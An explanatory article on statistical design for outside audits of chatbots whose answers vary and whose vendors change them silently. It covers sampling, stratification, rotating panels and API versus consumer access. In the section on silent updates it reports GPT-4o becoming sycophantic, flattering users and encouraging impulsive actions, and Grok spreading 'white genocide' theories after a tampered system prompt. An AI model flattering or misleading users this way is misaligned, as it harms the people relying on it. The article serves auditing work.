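# Statistical design for auditing chatbots whose answers vary and whose models change

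## Why a chatbot's answers vary, and why outsiders audit them

A chatbot audit is a structured test of a conversational AI service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. The auditor sends the service a set of questions, scores the answers against a stated standard and reports how often they fall short. An outside auditor sees only the questions and answers, not the internal records of the vendor, the company that offers the chatbot. Auditing is difficult because the same question can get a different answer a minute later, and because the vendor can change the service without telling anyone. An auditor who counts more errors in March than in February has to work out whether the chatbot got worse or the difference is due to chance. Statistical design means choosing the questions, the number of times to ask them and the decision rules in advance, so that the auditor can tell these two explanations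 apart.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot gives wrong public information, such as voting deadlines or benefit rules. The auditor writes 400 prompts, each a question in fixed wording. Every week, the auditor sends each prompt 3 times, each time in a fresh session, and collects 1,200 answers. Each time a prompt is sent is a repeat, the week's complete pass is a round, and the unchanging set of 400 prompts is a panel. The chatbot's true error rate is 10%, but the auditor does not know this.

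### How a model draws its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. For a token i with score z_i, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

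where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-service agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
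|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every row, but the agent denies the request in about 2% of runs at temperature 1 and about 8% at temperature 2. After drawing a token, the software adds it to the text and computes new scores for the next one, so a different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

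At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, but its answers still differ in practice. In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the real cause is not the common explanation, which is that graphics processors (GPUs) run many calculations in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same result each time, down to the last bit.

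He's own explanation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests that arrive together as one batch, and the low-level GPU routines choose their order of addition partly by the size of the batch, which rises and falls with traffic. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times, and where two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that difference is enough to swap them. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what others send.

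To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the routines were rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some tuning. An outside auditor cannot make a vendor accept that slowdown. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the same prompt producing different text at temperature zero depending on whether the server processes it alone or in a batch.

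*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs can also change the answers significantly, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, note that a commercial service is likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. The split in the Feynman answers does not affect their accuracy, because Queens is in New York City. But in models that reason at length before answering, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a different final answer. At ordinary temperatures, the random draw causes much more variation than these numerical differences do. For an auditor, the temperature-zero results mainly show that asking once at temperature zero does not eliminate the noise.

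### What the product adds

A consumer chatbot is a model with a lot of software around it. The vendor places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. The service may pass a question to one of several models, and Chauvin and colleagues mention that some providers may switch to lighter models at peak hours or serve different variants for different queries. Many chatbots search the web, so their answers change as the web changes. Some keep a memory of earlier conversations, so two people who type the same words are sending the model different inputs. These sources of variation would remain even if an auditor could fix the model's random draws.

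An episode from July 2025 shows that web content and hidden instructions can both change a chatbot's answers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that when a user asked its model Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI also said that the question "What do you think?" led the model to look up what the company or Musk had said on the topic. xAI changed this behaviour by editing a few lines of the model's hidden instructions.

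### Changes that users learn of later

A silent update is a change to a model, its instructions or its serving system that the vendor does not announce. xAI's chatbot Grok had three well-documented silent updates in 2025. In February, it temporarily refused to use sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Users found the instruction themselves because xAI had made the prompt public.

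The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. According to an xAI statement reproduced by VentureBeat, an unauthorized edit to the prompt of the Grok bot on X directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the bot's answers that week included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa, and that xAI conceded somebody had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. Then, late on July 7, an update to code elsewhere in the system brought discarded instructions back into use for 16 hours, until xAI took the bot offline, according to the company's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In each case the fault was in the instructions around the model, so an auditor who checked only the model's version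 name would probably have missed it.

In OpenAI's case, the model itself changed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt that Sunday night as a stopgap and began a full rollback on Monday, April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that it had expected a subtle change and so "didn’t proactively announce it". OpenAI had launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. Its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy.

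For about six weeks in 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse, but their complaints were inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that three unrelated product changes had overlapped, each affecting different users on a different schedule, while the underlying model weights stayed the same. One change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Another, on April 16, told the model to be less wordy, which hurt its coding, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. Anthropic wrote that the early reports were "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback" and that its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem. Anthropic had trouble telling a real decline from ordinary variation even with its own logs, so an outsider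 who has only the chatbot's answers will not be able to do it by eye.

A model's behavior can also change without anyone deciding to change it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions faults in Anthropic's serving systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks. The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware provider after a machine failed. An endpoint, the address at which software queries a model, can stay available and fast during such changes.

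### Who audits from outside

A compliance check made in January is of little use to regulators if the service has changed by June. Academic researchers need to know whether a published result still holds. Fact-checkers and journalists test whether chatbots repeat false claims or mislead people on matters such as elections and health. Advocacy groups do similar work for the people they represent. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after extensive testing. The chatbot failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Vendors also pay some auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by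 December 31, 2026. Hired auditors may get inside access, but the others mostly have to send prompts and read the replies.

### Two older crafts

In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist at the telephone equipment maker Western Electric, drew the first control chart to tell noise from change. The chart plots a measurement over time, with a limit above and below the average. Manufactured parts always differ slightly, and Shewhart argued that most of the differences come from many small "chance causes" that are part of the process. Occasionally something specific goes wrong, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of material, which he called an "assignable cause". A point outside the limits is a reason to look for such a cause. Points inside the limits call for no action, because readjusting the machine after every ordinary variation makes its output more variable. Shewhart set the limits at three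 standard deviations from the average, so that searches for a cause would seldom be wasted. A standard deviation is the typical distance of a measurement from the average.

Algorithm audits grew out of field experiments on discrimination. From the 1960s and 1970s on, researchers and civil-rights groups sent matched pairs of people, alike except for race, to ask about the same flat or job. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on internet platforms, whose code outsiders cannot read. The best-known result is probably from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 test of three commercial face-analysis systems, which misjudged the sex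 of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases and of lighter-skinned men in at most 0.8%. Chatbot auditors use the same kind of controlled input, changing one thing while holding everything else constant and comparing the answers. Many of the earlier audits tested a system only once, however, which is of limited use when the system may change the following week. To detect such changes, auditors need repeated tests and the control charts that Walter Shewhart developed for monitoring manufacturing.

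### The statistics, with a ten-sided die

A chatbot with a 10% error rate is like a ten-sided die with one face marked "wrong", where each throw stands for one answer. The *proportion* of wrong throws is their number divided by the total. *Variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much single results scatter. If a wrong throw counts as 1 and any other as 0, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

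If you throw the die 400 times, you would expect 40 wrongs, though you will rarely get exactly 40. The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to sampling, between the observed proportion and the true one. For independent throws, it is the square root of the variance divided by the number of throws, √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many throws.

Suppose someone hides the markings and you have to estimate the rate from the throws. You count 44 wrongs in 400 throws, or 11%. A *95% confidence interval* runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to two above, here from 7.9% to 14.1%. The 95% means that if many people each threw the die 400 times and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

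Suppose you know from long experience that the die gives 10% wrongs, and you suspect that somebody has swapped it. The *null hypothesis* is that nobody has. You throw 400 times, which should give about 40 wrongs, and get 55. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this far from 40 if the null hypothesis is true, and here it lies between 0.01 and 0.02. Because the calculation assumes the old die and doesn't factor in how common swaps are, this is not a 1 or 2% chance that the die is the old one, though people often read it that way.

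Suppose you raise an alarm whenever the count is 52 or more, or 28 or fewer. With the old die, this happens in roughly 5% of rounds, and each of these alarms is a *false alarm*. An auditor who applied the rule every week would get two or three a year from a chatbot that never changed. *Power* is the chance that the rule detects a real change of a stated size. If the true rate rises to 15%, that chance is about 88% in a single round. If the rate rises only to 12%, the chance is about 30%, so a week without an alarm is weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed. Wider alarm limits would reduce both false alarms and power, and only more data can improve one without worsening the other.

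Unlike the die, which has the same 10% chance of a wrong answer on every throw, a chatbot gets some questions right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. A panel of 400 prompts is therefore more like 400 differently loaded dice. In the public-information audit, 0.06 of the 0.09 variance comes from differences between prompts and 0.03 from chance variation between answers to the same prompt, so the auditor learns less from 1,200 answers to 400 prompts than from 1,200 answers to 1,200 different prompts.

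## Deciding what to measure and drawing the prompts

An estimand is the exact quantity an audit is meant to estimate. "The chatbot's error rate" is too vague to be an estimand because it doesn't specify which questions count, how users word them, who is asking, or what makes an answer wrong. Two careful auditors who settle these points differently can report very different error rates for the same chatbot.

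### A fixed list or a population

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes two estimands that are often conflated in test scores. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to them. The public-information audit can estimate either the error rate on its 400 prompts or the error rate over all the questions of this kind that people might ask.

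The share of wrong answers estimates both the error rate on the 400 prompts and the error rate in the population they represent, but the standard errors differ. For the 400 prompts alone, the only source of chance is variation between repeats of the same prompt. This within-prompt variance is 0.03, so with 1,200 answers the standard error is √(0.03/1,200) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. For the population, the choice of prompts also matters, because a different 400 might have been easier or harder. Including the between-prompt variance of 0.06 gives a standard error of √(0.06/400 + 0.03/1,200) = 0.013, or 1.3 points. If the measured rate is 11%, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 12% for the 400 prompts and roughly 8.4% to 13.6% for the population.

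The difference can decide a comparison. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three common benchmarks, and NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of their number. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy and needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. (The paper's own preferred method, the mixed model, makes more assumptions and yields tighter intervals.)

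The fixed list is usually the better estimand for detecting a change from one week to the next, because its smaller standard error makes a real change easier to see. A public statement such as "one answer in ten is wrong" is about a population, so to make it the auditor needs to draw prompts at random from a defined population. If the auditor instead wrote 400 questions that seemed important, the result applies only to those questions, and writing 4,000 would not make it apply to a wider population.

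### What counts as a failure

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked six models 20 questions about voting in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that 29% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. If only outdated or inaccurate answers count as errors, the rate for the same set of answers is 12%.

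An average also counts all errors equally. Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day in two of its answers, a far worse mistake than omitting one of several accepted forms of identification. An auditor who cares about the worst mistakes needs a separate estimand, the rate of serious failures, with its own written definition. In the public-information audit, this could be the share of answers that would cause a person who followed them to lose a vote or a benefit. Serious failures may be so rare that an auditor can learn little about them from a low average error rate.

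Consistency is another quantity, separate from the error rate. A chatbot that always gets the same 40 of the 400 prompts wrong has a 10% error rate, and so does one that gets every prompt wrong one time in ten. If one of those 40 prompts is about a deadline, everyone who asks the first chatbot about it gets the wrong date, while users of the second would usually discover the mistake by asking again. NIST found a milder version of this contrast between two sets of reasoning problems, with a group of models averaging roughly 83% on each. The models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, on word problems about small tables than on problems about logical validity.

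An auditor who asks each prompt once can't tell these cases apart. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each prompt once, and they describe their results as a snapshot of each model and the gaps between models as only indicative. Researchers at Princeton have gone much further, scoring 14 models on 12 reliability metrics.

The estimand should also specify the type of user. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections while holding the search results fixed. When the model had a stored memory that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. An error rate measured on accounts without stored memories may therefore not hold for users who have them. The estimand should specify the unit of evaluation as well. *When Both Sides Adapt*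 (2026) distinguishes evaluations whose unit is a single prompt from those whose unit is a simulated conversation or a real user. The public-information audit uses single prompts, so its 10% figure does not cover conversations in which a user argues back for ten turns.

### What to write down first

Before collecting any answers, the auditor should write down the quantity, the smallest change that matters, the false-alarm rate they will tolerate and what they will do after an alarm. For the public-information audit, the plan could be as short as this:

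> We estimate the share of wrong answers to English-language questions about voting and benefits, asked in a fresh session on an account with no memory. The smallest change that matters to us is a rise from 10% to 15%. We accept one false alarm a year on average. After an alarm we send all the prompts again the next day, and we write to the vendor if the rise is still there.

Deciding what to measure in advance stops the auditor from choosing between a 29% headline and a 12% headline after seeing the data. The smallest change that matters determines the size of the audit, because smaller changes take more answers to detect. The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what the auditor does after an alarm. An auditor who only repeats the test can tolerate several false alarms a year, while one who issues a press release probably can't.

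### Where the prompts come from

A sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. For a chatbot audit, the ideal frame would be a complete record of what users ask, which only the vendor has. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled from such a record and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard, the sample held about 1.1 million conversations with identifying details removed, and automatic classifiers sorted the messages so that no researcher read them. An outsider can therefore take rough topic shares from the study, but no actual questions. The shares also go out of date. According to a summary by the United Nations University, information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% over the period studied.

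Even with access to logs, an auditor has to be careful when comparing chatbots, because people choose which one to use. If programmers prefer one service and students another, the two logs contain different questions from different people. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) therefore defines the target as how well each model would perform if the full population used it, which raw logs can't show.

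Search-engine queries are easier to get and reflect what people want to know. But people who type "voter registration deadline ohio" into a search box may write three sentences about their situation to a chatbot. Surveys show who asks and what they ask about, but seldom the words they use. Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* reports that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for election information, and that most of them had looked for information about candidates or issues. An auditor who wrote prompts only about deadlines and identification would leave out much of that use. This omission could matter a great deal, because States United, a US organisation, found that ChatGPT gave incomplete candidate lists for nearly 90% of the organisation's queries about governors' races.

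A list of prompts from experts will lean towards the questions they know are risky. ISD checked its prompts with current and former election officials and picked ten states partly for recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their rates reflect these higher-risk settings and do not estimate typical performance nationwide. AI Watchman, a system that checks every week which topics models refuse to discuss, has a broader frame. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes building that frame from over 3,000 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. However, the number of Wikipedia pages on a subject is a poor guide to how often people ask a chatbot about it.

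In practice an auditor will probably merge several sources, delete duplicates, record what is missing and let a random-number generator pick the prompts.

### The list that held only primes

The best-known audit of a changing chatbot had a problem with its sampling frame. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number is prime. On 500 such questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) wrote of "wild fluctuations" in the technology's abilities. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and the paper seemed to confirm it.

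All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would score 100% and one that always answered "no" would score zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. In most cases the models listed the divisors to try but answered without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor judged all four versions equally bad at the task.

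A later version of the study added composite numbers and still reported a drop for GPT-4, from 84% to 51%. The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on which numbers were tested.

The study's programming result had a similar problem, this time with the definition of an error. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code although the prompt had asked for code only. With the marks removed, the success rate rose from about 50% to 70% between the two versions. The 10% was the right figure for someone whose software pasted the answers straight into another program, but it was badly misleading for anyone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 could still program.

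Chen and colleagues found real drift, meaning a change over time in the distribution of a chatbot's answers, and their critics agreed that the behaviour had changed. But the data could not support the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at recognising primes, because that claim covers a population that includes composite numbers and the sampling frame contained only primes.

### Strata, weights and how many prompts each topic gets

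Stratified sampling prevents this kind of gap. The auditor divides the frame into groups called strata, such as topics, and draws prompts separately from each one, so none is left out by accident. Each stratum has a weight, which is its share of the population. To get the overall error rate, the auditor multiplies each stratum's error rate by its weight and adds the results.

Suppose an auditor must decide how to divide 400 prompts between two topics, voting and benefits. Voting questions make up 80% of use, and the chatbot gets 5% of them wrong. Benefits questions make up the other 20%, and it gets 30% of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

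If each prompt is asked once, a stratum with weight W, standard deviation S and n prompts adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall estimate. Adding one more prompt there reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the auditor could gain precision by moving a prompt there, so the best split makes the reductions equal. That happens when n is proportional to W × S. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (2026) notes that the same problem arises in auditing and testing machine-learning systems.

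For voting, S is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218, and W × S is 0.174. For benefits, S is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458, and W × S is 0.092. Voting therefore gets 0.174/0.266 of the 400 prompts, or 262, and benefits gets 138.

| How the auditor splits the 400 prompts | Voting | Benefits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw, no strata | about 320 | about 80 | 1.50 points |
| In proportion to use | 320 | 80 | 1.41 points |
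| Equally | 200 | 200 | 1.39 points |
| Weight times standard deviation | 262 | 138 | 1.33 points |

Benefits questions make up a fifth of use but get more than a third of the prompts. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) credits Neyman with the insight that an efficient sample need not be a miniature of the population. The auditor must then weight each topic by its share of use when computing the result. An unweighted average over the 262 voting prompts and 138 benefits prompts would be 13.6%, well above the true 10%.

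The gains in the table are modest, and gains with real models have been similar. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided a large multiple-choice test into five strata and compared several ways of splitting the sample among them with plain random sampling. Equal and proportional splits reduced the mean squared error by about 9%. A split that also used estimates of how variable each stratum was reduced it by about 16%.

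The auditor doesn't know the standard deviations in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot of ten scored items per stratum, then distributes the rest of the budget. Before computing them, it adds half a correct answer and half a wrong one to each stratum's pilot. Without this correction, a stratum with no errors in its pilot would appear to have no variance and would get almost no further prompts. With a true error rate of 5%, ten answers contain no error about 60% of the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work showing that noise from a small pilot can make the resulting split worse than a balanced one. An auditor who doubts the pilot estimates can move only part of the way from a proportional split towards the one calculated from them.

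The public-information audit does not use this refinement. It draws its 400 prompts as a single random sample from the whole frame, with each question's chance of selection proportional to how often people ask it. The results are somewhat less precise, but every prompt counts equally, and the auditor does not have to revise the split when the chatbot improves on one topic.

### Wordings, languages and answers that expire

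People ask the same thing in many ways, and a prompt fixes one of them. *Position* (2025) compared the accuracy of seven small open models on the original wording of eight tests with their accuracy over natural rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording was systematically different, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On one test, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than the larger on the original wording but lower over the rewordings. If the estimand is about users, the auditor should sample wordings too, for example by drawing one at random for each question and keeping it for as long as the prompt stays in the panel. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the estimand for each question as the average over wordings. The bias from using a single official wording is separate from the variance that differences in wording add.

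A translation is also a new prompt, and languages work well as strata. ISD asked the same questions in English and Spanish, which makes its comparison fairly clean. Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete, against 55% of the Spanish ones. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5 (89% against 82%) than for Muse Spark (61% against 38%). Translated prompts assume that Spanish speakers want to know the same things as English speakers, so an auditor who wants the error rate that Spanish speakers actually encounter needs a sampling frame of questions that Spanish speakers ask.

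*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, used a mix of shared and local questions. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested four assistants in 14 languages, and each broadcaster's own journalists scored the answers. A difference between two languages could therefore come from the assistant, the local news or the scorers. The report leaves firm comparisons between languages to future research designed for them.

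An audit needs both time-stable and time-dependent prompts, labelled in advance and reported separately. A question about the minimum voting age is time-stable because the answer will probably be the same next month, while one about a registration deadline is time-dependent because the deadline may move after a court ruling. If a chatbot starts to answer a time-stable prompt differently, the chatbot or something it reads must have changed. If its answer to a time-dependent prompt changes, the world may have changed, and the auditor has to update the answer key before scoring. An unchanged chatbot can also become wrong when the correct answer changes. In ISD's audit, 20% of DeepSeek's English answers relied on past election cycles, and some of those answers would have been right two years before.

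### Keeping the panel fresh

Asking the same prompts every week makes changes easier to spot. It also creates a record that nobody can reconstruct afterwards, which is the main argument for continuous monitoring over one-off audits in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026). In September 2025, AI Watchman's weekly panel picked up a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate was back to normal a week later, so a quarterly audit would very likely have missed the rise.

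A panel that never changes becomes outdated, however, as users move on to new topics and laws change. Its prompts may also leak into developers' training data. A developer who trains on the test questions will score well on them without necessarily improving on anything else. NIST's new testing programme, launched in July 2026, uses datasets that developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An outside auditor can keep the answer key and scoring rules private, but has to send every prompt to the vendor. After 50 weekly rounds, the vendor has received each of the 400 prompts 150 times.

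A rotating panel is a compromise that official statistics have used for decades. The US Current Population Survey interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight, then interviews it for another four, so three-quarters of the sample stays the same from month to month. If the auditor of the public-information service replaced 20 of the 400 prompts each week, successive rounds would share 380 prompts and each prompt would stay in the panel for 20 weeks.

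Rotating prompts can produce a false trend. If the chatbot gets 20% of the 20 incoming prompts wrong and got 10% of the outgoing ones wrong, the panel's error rate rises by half a percentage point although the chatbot hasn't changed. To avoid this, the auditor measures the weekly change on the 380 prompts that both weeks share, and tests new prompts for a few rounds before they replace old ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) treats an old and a refreshed question set as two samples from the same domain and checks whether they rank models in the same order. If the rankings differ, that is a reason to investigate, since the difference may come from the models or from how the new questions were written.

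Auditors can also use fresh prompts to test for leakage. If the chatbot improves on prompts it has received for months but not on new ones drawn from the same frame, the improvement is probably specific to those prompts. Publishing only retired prompts lets others check the work without revealing the current panel.

How quickly the auditor should rotate prompts depends on the estimand. If it is the rate on a fixed list, any replacement changes the list, so the auditor should replace only prompts whose answers no longer make sense. But a panel left unchanged for two years would no longer represent a population that shifts as quickly as ChatGPT's uses did in 2024 and 2025.

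### The 2024 election study

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues applied many of these ideas in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). They wrote 573 questions by hand and made 22 versions of each, one unchanged and 21 with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", for a total of 12,606 prompts. They also included 32 baseline questions from standard tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and medicine. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, they sent most of the prompts to 12 models nearly every day, and some of them weekly to save money. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* gives the total as over 16 million responses. The team spent about $33,500, plus $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google.

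The design separates 158 "endogenous" questions, whose answers the campaign should not affect, from 415 "exogenous" ones, whose answers may change as events unfold. Endogenous questions include when the election takes place and how a candidate voted before 2024, while exogenous ones include how a given state will vote. If the answers to endogenous questions change, the model is the likely cause, whereas a change in the exogenous answers alone could come from the news. Baseline questions unrelated to elections help identify updates that affect everything. As a further check, eight of the models had no internet access. Another, from Perplexity, had built-in search, and the team connected three more to Google.

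The panel went out of date almost as soon as the study began, when Joe Biden left the race on July 21. The team added Kamala Harris to the questions two days later and kept the ones about Biden to avoid breaking the series.

To compare thousands of free-text answers, the team converted each into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then calculated its distance from the average answer to the same prompt over the whole period. This distance captures drift of any kind, but it doesn't measure whether the answers became more or less accurate.

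Three sudden and lasting shifts stood out. The October 2 shift affected only GPT-4o and occurred because the name "gpt-4o" began to refer to a newer version of the model. On September 3, several Claude and GPT models shifted together, but Gemini 1.0 Pro did not, and there was another shift on September 24. Cen and colleagues found no clear explanation for either September shift. The differences were small. For example, before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically opened its reply to a question about vote shares by saying that accurate prediction was not possible, and afterwards it opened with an apology.

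A shift at two rival companies on the same day is odd, especially because the team was querying a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The auditors' own software seems at least as likely a cause as simultaneous silent updates. The team did start querying a different Perplexity model on September 3, though the paper doesn't connect this with the shift.

Separating the two kinds of question only partly worked. Around September 24, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answers to exogenous questions but not to endogenous ones, even in the version without internet access. Under the design, this pattern points to news as the cause, but no news could have reached that model. Something in the service had probably changed, mainly affecting the election answers. Answers from the models without internet access also fluctuated from day to day at temperature zero, and the team could not identify the cause.

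To save money, the team cut off every answer after 128 tokens. The models with search often used those tokens to restate the question, so their truncated answers looked artificially alike. This may have hidden some real changes, and a rise in incomplete answers could explain an apparent shift in the search-equipped GPT-4o in October.

The prompt variations and opinion questions produced clearer results. Every model changed its answers somewhat when the user stated an identity. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 mostly the least. Many models refused to predict the election winner. When the team inferred a winner from the models' exit-poll predictions, the same model sometimes favoured Harris and sometimes Trump, depending on the poll question. Cen and colleagues note that the bands in their charts are not confidence intervals, because the averages are taken over questions they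 chose themselves, so the results are about a fixed list, in NIST's terms.

The team queried the models through companies' developer interfaces, not the consumer chatbots that voters use, which can have different hidden instructions and safeguards. Most chatbot services had message limits too strict for a panel of 12,000 prompts, and the team would have needed new accounts every day to keep one day's questions from influencing the next day's answers.

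## Collecting the answers: access, sessions and timetable

An auditor can reach a chatbot through its consumer interface (the website or app for ordinary users) or through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. APIs are convenient, and the 2024 election study relied on them, but their answers can differ from those users see.

### Consumer interface or API

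Through an API, the auditor can automate everything, write the system prompt and often choose the temperature. Some vendors also let customers pin a dated version. For example, "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" is one fixed version of a model, while "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" refers to whichever version is newest. Pinning removes one source of change, but the audit then misses updates that users receive. An API also bypasses the product's own instructions, and Grok's faults in 2025 were in those instructions.

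Wang, Baumann and colleagues (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026) sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. They asked each question five times by each route and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. One of the largest differences was on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word in a sentence refers to, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. On a test of social bias, the same model scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

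The team then tried to make the API behave like the consumer product. Adding publicly circulated system prompts made repeated API answers about as inconsistent as those in the consumer interface, but hardly changed the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. The team couldn't confirm that the API and the consumer interface used the same version of each model, so different versions may explain part of the gap.

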